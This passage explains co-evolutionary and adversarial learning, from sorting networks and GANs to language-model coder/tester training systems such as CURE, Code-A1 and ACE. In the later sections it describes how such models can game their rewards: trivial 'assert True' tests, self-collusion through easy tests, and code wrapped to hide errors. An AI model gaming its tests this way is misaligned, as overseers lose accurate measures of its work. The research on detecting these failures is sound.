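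The champions beat or tied with a growing share of these programs as the rounds went on. One of the strongest champions beat 80% of them and tied with another 4%. The champions also improved when each program faced only the latest champion, so the improvement did not require a long archive. The archive's clearest effect was to reduce cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three champions in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and found 77% fewer when they used ten past champions rather than one.

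The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of changing opponents from the effect of a longer search. Each round started from the earlier champions, so later programs had been rewritten many more times than the programs evolved against one fixed opponent. Kumar and colleagues do not report a search of equal length against a fixed opponent, which would show how much of the improvement came from changing opponents.

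Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues scored each champion against all the human-written programs, and these score profiles grew more similar across the 96 runs, although the code did not. They compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend was weak and showed up only when they combined many runs. If the trend continues, restarting the loop from a different program will be a poor way to find new kinds of opponent, because later champions will tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

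## How does it differ from an ordinary genetic algorithm and from adversarial training?

A genetic algorithm searches for high-scoring candidates, and co-evolution is one way to set their scores. Hillis combined the two by running one genetic algorithm on the models and another on the tests, so that each population's scores depended on the other. Adversarial training also pairs a model with a search for difficult inputs, but it usually trains a single model, and its search needs the right answer for every input it tries.

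### A score that moves

In an ordinary genetic algorithm, a candidate's score normally stays the same unless the candidate changes. If the score is the number of 1s in a string, a string with six 1s scores 6 in every generation, so a program can calculate the score once and store it. In co-evolution, the score also depends on the opponent. An unchanged sorting network may sort all ten lists in one parasite but only six of the ten in the next. Bongard and Lipson point out that even the ranking of two candidates can depend on a third. The program therefore has to keep rescoring old candidates.

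A search isn't co-evolutionary just because its scores change. In Hillis's runs without parasites, a network's score depended partly on which random lists came up, whereas in the runs with parasites, the lists changed in response to the networks' faults.

Neither side has to use a genetic algorithm. Jha and colleagues used a constraint solver, and Kumar and colleagues used a language model. If the candidates are neural networks, they can also be improved with gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each of a network's internal numbers would raise or lower its score, so a program can improve all the numbers at once instead of trying random mutations. This requires a score that changes smoothly. A sorting network either contains an exchange or doesn't, so it has no gradient, but a mutation can still add an exchange.

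### Adversarial training

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network classify it wrongly. Adversarial training searches for such changes and trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the goal in one formula:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ max<sub>δ in S</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

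- θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers.
- x is an input and y is its right answer. E means the average over all such pairs.
- δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount.
- L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is.

The inner maximization searches for the allowed change to each input that increases the network's loss the most. The outer minimization adjusts the network to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

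For example, suppose a classifier outputs yes when 3x<sub>1</sub> − 2x<sub>2</sub> is positive, and yes is the right answer for the input (0.5, 0.6). The expression equals 0.3, so the classifier is right. If each input number may change by up to 0.1, the most harmful change produces (0.4, 0.7). The expression then equals −0.2, and the classifier wrongly outputs no. Training adjusts the weights, 3 and −2, to correct this.

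Finding the most harmful change exactly is much harder for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with a method called projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point in the allowed range and repeatedly moves the input a small step in a direction that raises the loss, bringing it back to the edge whenever it leaves the range. They ran this from 100,000 starting points for each of five images, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. A single search therefore seems to come close to the worst change that gradients can find. This helps explain why adversarial training can work without a population of attacks, although the formula gives no guarantee about changes outside S.

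### Who needs the right answer, and when?

The right answer, y, stays fixed in the formula while the search changes the input. This is reasonable if S contains only small changes, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. The label for one picture can therefore be used for every allowed variation of it.

A search for disagreement has no y. With *k* models, f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>k</sub>, its goal is:

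max<sub>x</sub> spread of [ f<sub>1</sub>(x), f<sub>2</sub>(x), …, f<sub>k</sub>(x) ]

The oracle supplies an answer only after the search has chosen x, whereas an adversary searching the same inputs would need the right answer for each one it tried.

But an adversary can find errors that all the models share. In the earlier example, four models wrongly rejected 010, so their disagreement on that string was 0, but a search that had the right answer would have given it the highest possible score. An adversary also needs only one model, whereas disagreement needs at least two. However, the adversary in Mądry and colleagues' formula stays close to a labelled example, while a search for disagreement can reach an input unlike any in the record.

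The rewards also differ from those in adversarial training, where one side raises a number, L, and the other lowers it. In the estimation-exploration algorithm, each model is scored only against the hidden system's answers, so disagreeing with other models doesn't lower its score. If models were rewarded for agreeing, they could become copies of one another.

Hillis's method has features of both. It keeps a population on each side, but it rewards tests for causing failures, as an adversary does.

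### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, used a contest between two networks to produce new examples that resemble a set of real ones, such as photographs of faces. One network, the generator, produces images. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is real. Together they form a generative adversarial network, or GAN, with this formula:

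min<sub>G</sub> max<sub>D</sub> { E<sub>x</sub>[log D(x)] + E<sub>z</sub>[log(1 − D(G(z)))] }

- G is the generator, and G(z) is the image it produces from a list of random numbers, z.
- D is the discriminator, and D(x) is its estimate of the probability that image x is real.
- E<sub>x</sub> is an average over real images, and E<sub>z</sub> is an average over random lists.

The total is 0 if the discriminator is certain and correct about every image, and negative otherwise. Training the discriminator raises the total, and training the generator lowers it. If the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half, the total is −log 4, or about −1.39.

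For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is:

D(x) = p<sub>data</sub>(x) / (p<sub>data</sub>(x) + p<sub>g</sub>(x))

Here p<sub>data</sub>(x) and p<sub>g</sub>(x) measure how common an image x is among real and generated images, respectively. If one kind of image is three times as common among the real ones, the best discriminator gives it a 0.75 probability of being real, and the generator can improve by producing more of that kind. Against the best discriminator, the generator does best only when its images have the same distribution as the real ones.

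Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training reaches this point, but the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is optimal at every step. In the published version of the paper, they say that the proofs do not apply to the networks people use in practice.

GANs can have a problem much like disengagement. Early in training, the discriminator may confidently reject almost every generated image, leaving the generator very little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues address this by training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))). If the discriminator gives an image a 1% chance of being real, the new goal produces a learning signal 99 times as strong as the old one would. This works because the discriminator gives graded scores, so an image rated at 1% still counts as better than one rated at 0.1%. In Cartlidge's numbers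 game, by contrast, two models that lose every contest get the same score, however close they came to winning.

A GAN doesn't need a separate oracle to check the discriminator's answers, because the program records which images came from the data set and which from the generator. But the GAN's only information about what real images look like comes from the data set.

Goodfellow and colleagues also distinguish GANs from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an existing classifier fail. Finding such inputs doesn't train a generator. They add that a GAN can't model discrete data, because the gradient has to pass through the generated output. Text is discrete, as are the programs and sorting networks that genetic algorithms can handle.

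GANs dominated image generation for several years before other methods overtook them. Interviewed in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), Goodfellow attributed much of this to the complexity of training one network inside the training of another. Many image generators still use this kind of adversarial training as one component.

| | Genetic algorithm | Co-evolution by disagreement | Adversarial training | GAN |
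|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model side produces | Candidate solutions | Candidate models of a hidden system | A classifier's answers | Imitations of real examples |
| What the test side produces | No test side | Inputs that divide the models | Harmful changes to labelled inputs | Estimates of whether an example is real |
| What the model side is rewarded for | A high score on a fixed function | Matching all recorded answers | Low loss on altered inputs | Imitations that the discriminator rates as real |
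| What the test side is rewarded for | No test side | Disagreement between models | High loss | Telling real examples from imitations |
| Who supplies the truth | Whoever wrote the fitness function | The hidden system, for chosen tests only | Whoever labelled the original inputs | The set of real examples |
| One opponent or many | None | Several models against each test | One classifier against one change per input | One generator against one discriminator |
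| What is kept at the end | The best solution | The best model and the record of answers | The classifier | The generator |

### Turing learning

In 2013, a year before the GAN paper, Li, Gauci and Groß at the University of Sheffield evolved models against classifiers meant to distinguish them from a real system. The hidden system in their paper, *A Coevolutionary Approach to Learn Animal Behavior Through Controlled Interaction*, was a simulated animal whose speed depended on the light around it. Four numbers determined its behaviour, and two of them had an effect only if the light switched repeatedly between dark and bright without passing through a medium level.

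Each classifier was a small neural network that observed either the animal or a model for ten seconds and then classified it as one or the other. A model gained a point for every classifier that classified it as the animal, and a classifier gained a point for every correct answer. The classifiers also set the experimental conditions by controlling the light.

Over 100 runs, the evolved models typically came close to all four numbers. When the light changed at random, co-evolution found only the two easier ones. Random light was at a medium level about 80% of the time, so the animal rarely went through enough switches to reveal the other two. The models soon matched the animal in all the behavior the classifiers were likely to be shown. The classifiers' accuracy then fell back to about 50%, the two sides disengaged, and the models' hidden errors grew without limit.

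Li and colleagues also evolved models without classifiers, scoring them by the squared difference between their speed and the animal's under random light. This method found the same two numbers as co-evolution with random light. The improvement therefore came from letting the classifiers control the experiment, not from using them to score the models.

The method used far more trials than the estimation-exploration algorithm. Each of 100 classifiers observed the animal 100 times per generation, or ten million times in total over 1,000 generations. At ten seconds each, these observations would take more than three years with a real animal.

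Li, Gauci and Groß (2016), in *Turing learning*, gave the method its name, after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. The hidden system was now a swarm of simulated robots that gathered into a cluster. The classifiers saw how each robot moved but not what its sensor detected, and they no longer controlled the conditions. The rewards were:

model's reward = share of classifiers that judge it to be genuine

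classifier's reward = ½ × (share of genuine samples it gets right + share of imitations it gets right)

The second formula gives the two kinds of sample equal weight, so a classifier that calls everything genuine scores only one half.

In this study, judging models with a classifier did improve accuracy. A robot's left wheel ran at −0.7 when it saw nothing, which was 91.2% of the time, and at 1.0 when it saw another robot. Turing learning recovered both speeds accurately. A genetic search that minimised the squared difference in movement settled on about −0.54 for both, close to the weighted average of −0.55. Li and colleagues prove that minimising squared error leads to this average when a model and a real robot see different things at different moments. The proof doesn't cover every fixed measure. One that compared how often each speed occurred could, in principle, detect the two speeds.

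Swarms running the evolved models gathered as tightly as the original swarm, with no significant difference in any of 30 runs. On a second task, pushing objects together, the difference was not significant in 26 of 30 runs. Li and colleagues report that the method also worked with physical robots.

The classifiers were less reliable. Li and colleagues tested them on 14,641 models spread across the range of possible behaviours. The classifier with the highest score against its current opponents was usually 62% to 80% accurate, while the most accurate classifier in the same population was above 95%. By then the models had become very similar, so selection favoured classifiers that had overspecialised in detecting them.

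Li and colleagues describe GANs as an independent invention based on essentially the same idea. The main technical difference is that GANs train one network on each side using gradients, while the Sheffield researchers evolved two populations.

### Searching for disagreement between finished networks

*DeepXplore* (2017) describes a system that searches for inputs on which several similar, already trained neural networks give different answers. This is like running the exploration phase of Bongard and Lipson's algorithm without the estimation phase.

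Programmers had long used the same idea, called differential testing, on ordinary software. They run several programs that should do the same thing and look for differences in their output. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) explains that this gets around the lack of an oracle, so DeepXplore can find faulty behaviour without anyone labelling the inputs.

DeepXplore uses gradients to alter inputs within limits that keep them realistic, such as allowing only changes in lighting. It also favors inputs that raise neuron coverage. *RobOT* (2021) explains that an input covers a neuron, one of a network's small processing units, if it pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. Raising coverage is meant to reveal more of the network's faults, much as software testers try to run every line of a program to find bugs.

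DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial inputs. But neuron coverage only measures how many neurons are activated, so these figures alone don't show that the method finds more errors.

Later testing tools built mainly on the coverage measure. DeepGauge divided it into finer levels, and DeepHunter and ADAPT used those levels to guide their searches for new inputs. By 2021, according to *RobOT*, most work on testing neural networks relied on neuron coverage or a variant of it.

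Cognitive scientists have used disagreement between models to choose among existing ones. In 2020 Tal Golan and colleagues at Columbia University created images that neural networks classified differently, which they called controversial stimuli, and asked people what they saw. The hidden system was human vision, and the networks were competing models of it. Networks that had learned what images in general look like predicted people's judgements better than networks that had learned only to label images, but none predicted them fully. In 2023 Golan and colleagues applied the idea to language, using pairs of sentences for which two language models disagreed about which was more likely. Of the nine models they compared, GPT-2 best matched people's judgements, but it still had substantial shortcomings. Neither study used the disagreements to train better models.

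### Artificial curiosity and the dispute over GANs

In 1990, the same year as Hillis's paper on sorting networks, Jürgen Schmidhuber described an approach he calls artificial curiosity, which uses two neural networks. A controller chooses actions, and a world model predicts their effects. Training reduces the model's prediction error, while the controller gets a reward for increasing it. Once the model can predict an effect, the controller gets no reward for producing it again. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) compares the controller's actions to questions about what will happen.

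Noise can mislead both this reward and a search for disagreement. A controller could earn rewards forever by pointing a camera at a television showing static. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead. If the average error on static is 0.5 before and after training, the reward is 0. If training on something learnable reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1, the reward is 0.4. A 1997 version came closer to rewarding disagreement. When two learners expected different yes-or-no results from a computer experiment, they bet on the result, and the winner took a point from the loser.

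Schmidhuber (2019) argues that GANs are an application of artificial curiosity in which the generator is the controller and the discriminator is the world model. The effect of an output is 1 if the output belongs to a given set and 0 if it doesn't. The central structure matches, since the generator is trained to increase an error that the discriminator is trained to reduce. The parallel is weaker for the data, because a discriminator also trains on real images that the generator did not produce. Without them, the right answer would almost always be 0, and there would be little to predict.

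Goodfellow and colleagues had already responded to a different comparison, with Schmidhuber's method of predictability minimization. In this method, one network turns data into a set of numbers and another tries to predict each number from the rest. Training the first network to make the numbers unpredictable encourages each to carry separate information. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the most relevant earlier work on competing networks, but list three differences:

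- Competition alone is enough to train a GAN, while predictability minimization adds competition to some other task.
- In a GAN, one network's whole output becomes the other's input. Predictability minimization compares single numbers.
- A GAN is a minimax game, in which one side maximises what the other minimises. They describe predictability minimization as an ordinary problem of minimising one function.

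Schmidhuber rejects the third point and says predictability minimization is also a minimax game. Goodfellow wrote in 2017 that he saw no significant connection between the two methods. None of the three differences rebuts the later claim about artificial curiosity, which was a separate system.

Much of the dispute is about how much credit a shared mathematical structure deserves. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max formulas like the one for adversarial training back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who died in 1950, so neither side invented the general form. The 1990 system and GANs share a more specific feature, since each has two opposing neural networks that both learn. In Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, only the classifier learns, and the search for harmful changes starts again for every input.

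## Can language models write both the code and the tests that break it?

Language models can write both the candidate models and the tests when the candidate models are computer programs. A language model acting as the coder reads a task description and writes programs for it. The same language model or a different one acts as the tester and writes tests that might break those programs. A computer then runs the programs on the tests, and the results determine which programs and tests to keep, or which outputs to reward in training.

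A test here consists of an input and an expected output. The expected output is the hard part, because running a program shows what it does but not what it should do. Hillis could check any result by reading through the sorted list, and Bongard and Lipson could query the hidden system, but neither method works for a task described only in words. If the tester gets the expected output wrong, correct programs fail the test, and programs that make the same mistake pass it.

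*Nexus* (2025) examined by hand every incorrect test that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for seven standard collections of programming problems. In six of the collections, about 80% to 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output rather than a bad input.

Showing a language model the program it is testing can make its tests worse at finding faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues in which language models tended to write tests that matched what a program did instead of what it was meant to do. When the models wrote tests from faulty code, the tests' fault detection fell from 25% to about 14%.

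### One real fault and two false alarms

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list that contains at least one number. The coder writes this function:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function is wrong for lists of negative numbers, because it starts from 0. A correct version starts from the first number in the list. Here is how both versions do on four tests:

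| Input | Expected output | Faulty function | Correct function |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 9, 2] | 9 | 9, passes | 9, passes |
| [−3, −1] | −1 | 0, fails | −1, passes |
| [4, 9, 2] | 4 | 9, fails | 9, fails |
| [ ] | None | 0, fails | crashes, fails |

Only the second test exposes the fault. The third has a wrong expected output. The fourth uses an empty list, which the task rules out, so no output is right or wrong. Its expected output could have come from another accepted program that returns "None" for an empty list.

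The faulty function fails the last three tests, so a tester rewarded only for failures would get the same reward for each. Tests with wrong expected outputs are also much easier to write than tests that find real faults.

### CoCoEvo: programs and tests that check each other

*CoCoEvo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) evolved programs and tests in turn, without any trusted tests or solutions. A language model produced new programs by combining two existing ones or rewriting one. It wrote new tests using the current tests, the best program and a record of which lines of that program the tests had not yet run.

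A program's fitness depends on how many other programs behave like it:

program fitness = √(number of programs that pass the same tests) × (number of tests they pass)

Four programs that all pass the same six tests score √4 × 6 = 12 each, while a lone program that passes nine tests scores √1 × 9 = 9. The score rewards agreement between programs because some of the tests a lone program passes may be wrong in the same way as the program.

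CoCoEvo gives each test two scores: confidence, which is higher when fitter programs pass the test, and discrimination, which is highest when half the programs pass it. It keeps the tests that no other test beats on both scores, then drops any of these with below-average confidence. The second step is meant to remove tests that divide the programs only because the expected output is wrong.

The researchers used 80 contest problems published after March 2024 and removed the sample answers from the descriptions. They checked each final program against the contest site's own tests, an average of 644 per problem. Every method could call the language model 100 times to write or repair code.

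| Problems solved (%) | Picking a program at random | Repairing programs that fail generated tests | Picking by agreement, without evolution | CoCoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.25 | 33.00 | 46.25 | 49.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 44.00 | 42.00 | 47.50 | 55.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.00 | 29.25 | 41.25 | 45.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.00 | 60.75 | 72.50 | 76.25 |

Repairing programs to pass generated tests did worse than picking a program at random, because incorrect tests led the language model to change correct code.

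Li and colleagues also tried Hillis's rule of rewarding tests when programs fail them. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the share of problems solved fell to 37%, compared with 44% from picking at random, as faulty tests took over the population. The rule had worked for sorting because every failed test there revealed a real error in the program.

The benefit of evolving the tests is less certain. Without test evolution, CoCoEvo solved 51.75% of the problems instead of 55.75%, a difference of about three problems out of 80. Changing the schedule for combining and rewriting programs made a slightly larger difference. These figures are averages over five repeats of the final selection, so they don't show how much results would vary between whole runs.

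*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to train a language model as well as to choose between its programs. The coder earns a reward if its program is in the group that the agreement rule selects as probably correct. A tester rewarded only for agreeing with that group could write "assert True", a test that every program passes. So the system also adds small bugs to one of the selected programs and rewards tests that catch them.

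Without labelled data, this method improved the code of one seven-billion-parameter model by up to 14.5% relative to its starting performance. The agreement rule became less reliable during training because the coder and tester kept changing. Using ten labelled problems to readjust the rule raised the improvement to 21.6%. But agreement can't expose an error that most of the programs share, and training on agreement would teach the model to repeat that error.

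### CURE: one language model, two roles

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model as both coder and tester. Their method, CURE, needs some trusted tests for each training problem but no reference solutions. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each of about 4,500 problems.

The coder's reward is the number of trusted tests that its program passes. A program counts as correct if it passes all of them. The tester's reward then depends on how the correct programs do on the new test:

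- If every correct program passes, the reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail.
- If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass.

Suppose six of the 16 programs are correct. A test that all six pass and seven of the other ten fail scores 7. A test that all 16 pass scores 0. A test that the correct programs fail and four incorrect ones pass scores -4. This scoring doesn't distinguish a wrong test that every program fails from a test that is merely too easy, because both score 0.

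The rule comes from an analysis of what happens when a user generates many tests and picks the program that passes the most. With enough tests, a correct program will beat an incorrect one if:

p(1 − a) > (1 − p)b

Here p is the share of tests that are correct, a is the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and b is the chance that it passes an incorrect one. The left side is the correct program's advantage on correct tests, and the right side is the incorrect program's advantage on incorrect tests. The analysis assumes that correct programs always fail incorrect tests.

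In one experiment, after training with CURE's reward, incorrect programs passed correct tests 36.5% of the time (a) and incorrect tests 9.1% of the time (b). At those rates, choosing the program that passes the most generated tests works, given enough tests, even if only 13% of them are correct, because incorrect programs seldom make the mistake that a wrong test expects. If the coder and tester shared misconceptions and b rose to 80%, more than 56% of the tests would have to be correct, and below that level adding tests would make the choice worse.

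Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on five benchmarks. On average, training raised the share of correct tests by 37.8 percentage points, but the share of correct programs by only 5.3. When the models used 16 generated tests to choose the best of 16 programs, their choice was correct 9 points more often than before training.

### Code-A1: avoiding collusion

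Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that using one language model to write both the code and the tests creates a dilemma. If the model can see the program when it writes the tests, it can earn the coder's reward by writing trivial tests that the program is sure to pass. They call this self-collusion. If it can't see the program, it can only write generic tests, which miss faults specific to that program.

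Code-A1's starting rewards illustrate the problem. The coder's reward is the share of tests its program passes. Half of the tester's reward is for writing valid tests, and half is for the share of tests the program fails. If all the tests are valid and the program passes them all, the coder earns 1 and the tester 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If the program fails them all, the coder earns 0 and the tester 1, for a total of 1. A single language model trained to maximise the total would therefore earn more by writing easy tests.

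CURE avoids this incentive because its coder's reward comes only from trusted tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that collusion is a danger but don't measure it. In their single-model comparison, they hid the programs from the tester to prevent collusion.

One approach is to train two separate language models, one to write code and one to write tests, and show the tester each program. A reference solution supplies the correct output for each test. If the tester's expected output is wrong, the system replaces it and keeps the test. The mistake lowers the tester's reward but doesn't penalise correct code.

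The system also stores tests that programs have failed in a "Mistake Book" and removes them as programs learn to pass them. Once a problem has stored tests, the rewards are:

coder's reward = ½ × (share of stored tests passed + share of new tests passed)

tester's reward = ½ × (share of valid tests) + ½ × ½ × (share of stored tests passed − share of new tests passed + 1)

If a program passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, the coder earns 0.6. If all the new tests are also valid, the tester earns 0.85. The tester earns the most when its new tests are harder than the stored ones, and the coder loses reward if it can no longer pass the stored tests.

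One task was to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The coder's program fixed one number and searched for the other two by moving inward from both ends of the rest of the sorted list. After each match, it moved both ends one place without checking for repeated numbers. The program passed all eight human-written tests and all eight tests that the tester wrote before training. Before training, the tester had tried a list of four 0s, which doesn't expose the bug because the two ends meet after a single match. After training, it wrote the input [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, for which the program lists −2, 1, 1 twice.

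The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes and averaged their scores on three coding benchmarks:

| Average score (%) | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Trained on human-written tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model in both roles, programs hidden from the tester | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

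Code-A1 came first at every size, but its lead over human-written tests was never much more than one point. Letting the tester see the code seemed to help. In the smallest version, hiding the programs from it lowered the score from 56.95% to 55.00%. Removing the Mistake Book instead lowered the score to 55.78%.

The tester remained unreliable. On a separate benchmark, about 37% of the largest version's tests were correct, up from 28% before training. Code-A1 therefore needs reference solutions, which limits it to problems that somebody has already solved.

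### ACE: tests without expected outputs

Huang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *ACE*, avoided the problem of wrong expected outputs by having the tester write only inputs. The system runs each input on 16 candidate programs and records which finish normally and which crash or run out of time. An input counts as useful if at least one program finishes and at least one doesn't. If every program finishes, the input counts as unhelpful, and if none does, the system discards it as probably invalid. The system therefore uses disagreement between programs, but only about whether they finish normally.

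One language model plays both roles. Training makes it more likely to write useful inputs and less likely to write unhelpful ones. On the coding side, ACE gives each program this score:

program score = 0.6 × (share of trusted tests passed) + 0.4 × (share of new inputs on which it finishes)

A program must pass at least 80% of the trusted tests and finish on at least 30% of the new inputs. The language model then trains on at most the top two programs out of 16. So ACE doesn't need expected outputs for its new tests, but it still needs trusted tests to filter out programs that finish but give wrong answers.

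Relying on crashes to find faults can miss some, as the "largest number" example shows. Both versions of the function finish on [−3, −1], so ACE counts that input as unhelpful even though it reveals a real fault. On an empty list, the correct version crashes and the faulty one returns 0. ACE is supposed to discard inputs that break the task's rules, but if it missed this one, it would treat it as useful and lower the correct program's score. Huang and colleagues also warn that the coder could learn to wrap its code in instructions that hide errors, which would prevent crashes without fixing the faults.

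After five rounds, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved 46.7% of problems on the CodeContests benchmark at the first attempt, up from 41.7%. It gained 10.2 and 5.1 points on two other benchmarks. When the researchers replaced the trained tester with one that wrote the same number of tests but wasn't trained to break programs, the CodeContests score fell from 34.8% to 30.7%, which suggests that the choice of inputs mattered. The full system's 34.8% here is well below the 46.7% in the main results, so only the difference between the two versions is informative.

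Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. CURE's four-billion-parameter model scored 54.6% on CodeContests problems in its own paper and 24.0% in the ACE paper. The systems are easier to compare by how they get their right answers:

| System | Who writes the code and tests | Does the tester see the program? | Source of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoEvo | One language model, not trained further | Yes, the best one so far | Agreement between programs and tests |
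| CURE | One language model, trained in both roles | No | Trusted tests, which identify the correct programs |
| Code-A1 | Two language models, trained against each other | Yes | A reference solution |
| ACE | One language model, trained in both roles | No | Trusted tests for programs, but none for new inputs |

### An audit of evolving tests

Many systems, including Code-A1, run a new input on a single accepted program and treat the output as correct. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, examined how this shortcut affects the results. They used 142 programming tasks from earlier development work and 114 external ones. Each task had at least three independently written accepted programs and a set of real submissions that had been judged wrong.

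A language model read each task, with up to three examples, and wrote up to three tests. The researchers first looked only at inputs on which a panel of accepted programs all gave the same output. On the external tasks, the expected outputs matched the panel's 27.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 50.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. The panel confirmed every test in only 2.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's responses and 5.1% of Qwen3.5-9B's.

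In the next experiment, one accepted program supplied the expected outputs instead of the language model. A program evolved the tests by making six mechanical changes to their inputs. The researchers chose up to three tests that together caught as many as possible of one half of the faulty submissions, then measured how many of the other half those tests caught. They ran the remaining accepted programs only after choosing the tests, and then removed any test on which the accepted programs disagreed.

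| Tasks and language model | Apparent gain from evolving tests (points) | Gain after the audit (points) | Faults caught by evolved tests | Faults caught by resampled tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.6 | 0.0 | 20.4% | 39.2% |
| Development, Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4 | −1.5 | 39.1% | 48.8% |
| External, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.6 | 2.1 | 12.7% | 23.6% |
| External, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.6 | 2.2 | 15.1% | 21.1% |

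Relying on one accepted program inflated the gains by 9.5 to 14.9 points. Most of the apparent progress came from inputs like the empty list in the example, where programs give different outputs because the task doesn't define the correct one. Adding a second accepted program cut the apparent gains to about four points.

The last two columns compare evolution with resampling, which prompts the language model for more tests until there are as many candidates as evolution produces. Resampling caught 6 to 19 percentage points more of the faults, but it called the language model three times instead of once, so the comparison is fair only in the number of tests. On the external tasks, mechanically changing the examples in the problem statement caught 27.6% of faults, more than either method, without using a language model.

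The panel could also be wrong, so two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed 300 of the inputs on which it had disagreed. They didn't know which method had produced each input or how the programs had behaved. After weighting the sample to represent all such inputs, Liang and colleagues estimated that both reviewers would judge 94.4% of them invalid and 3.6% valid, so the audit removed only a few good tests.

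### Does feedback help the tester?

The mechanical changes ignored how programs had done on earlier tests, so Liang and colleagues also tried a three-round loop in which the language model saw which faulty programs each of its tests had caught. The share of faults caught was 6.1 points lower than with resampling for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 2.7 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B.

To find out whether the information itself made the difference, they added a placebo. It had the same instructions, number of rounds and amount of feedback, but shuffled which test had caught which fault. The placebo produced almost the same changes, a loss of 6.2 points and a gain of 3.2. The smaller model's loss probably came from the more complicated instructions, since fewer than 30% of its responses in later rounds were in the required format.

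In a follow-up on 138 other tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points with the smaller model and 0.3 with the larger one. The 2.0-point lead disappeared when the researchers gave both versions the same number of usable tests. They call the result inconclusive, partly because they designed the first placebo after seeing the results of real feedback. They also relaxed the follow-up's entry rules because too few tasks qualified.

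### What the audit implies for the other systems

The audit casts doubt on the rewards during training and on the claims about how good the generated tests are. It does not overturn the improvements in code from CoCoEvo, CURE, Code-A1 and ACE. All four measured the final programs with tests from outside the loop, so a tester could not raise those scores by writing invalid tests.

Code-A1 is the most exposed to invalid inputs because it accepts any input that the reference solution runs on without an error, as long as the test isn't a duplicate. Its tester could therefore earn rewards for inputs that the task doesn't allow, and the coder would then learn to copy whatever the reference solution does with them. CoCoEvo doesn't use a reference solution during evolution, but it does use one to measure the accuracy of its tests, so those figures could include invalid inputs too.

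CURE has some protection when several of its 16 programs are correct, because a test loses its positive reward if any correct program fails it. This works much like the audit's panel, except that a single language model wrote all the programs, so they are more likely to share a misunderstanding of the task. If only one program is correct, CURE relies on a single reference.

The finding that resampling beats evolution is harder to apply because Liang and colleagues evolved tests by altering inputs mechanically, while the other systems used a language model to write new ones. CoCoEvo's comparison with picking by agreement is a closer match, since both methods had the same number of calls for writing code. Evolution solved 3.5 to 8.25 percentage points more of the problems in that comparison. ACE's comparison with an untrained tester also favours the full system.

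The placebo result raises the question of why Code-A1's score fell when the tester could no longer see the program, since removing the program also made the instructions shorter and simpler. Showing the tester a different program for the same task would separate the two effects. If the score still fell, the tester would have been using the details of the program it was trying to break.

The audit covered only algorithmic tasks in Python and two fairly small language models from one family. Stronger models should write more accurate expected outputs, but the inflation would remain, because it arose even though an accepted program supplied every output. A stronger tester could also search more effectively for inputs on which the accepted program behaves oddly.

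## Why do models that set questions start repeating themselves?

Training makes a model set more of the kinds of question that earn a high reward, and the usual reward depends little or not at all on how often the model has set that kind before. The model therefore drifts towards a few kinds of question. This problem, called diversity collapse, is common in self-play, where copies of one language model supply each other's tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists it among the characteristic failures of self-improvement loops that lack a reliable check on their output.

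### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one language model. One copy, the question-asker, writes maths problems. The other, the solver, answers each problem ten times. Nobody supplies the right answers, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The question-asker's reward for a question is:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

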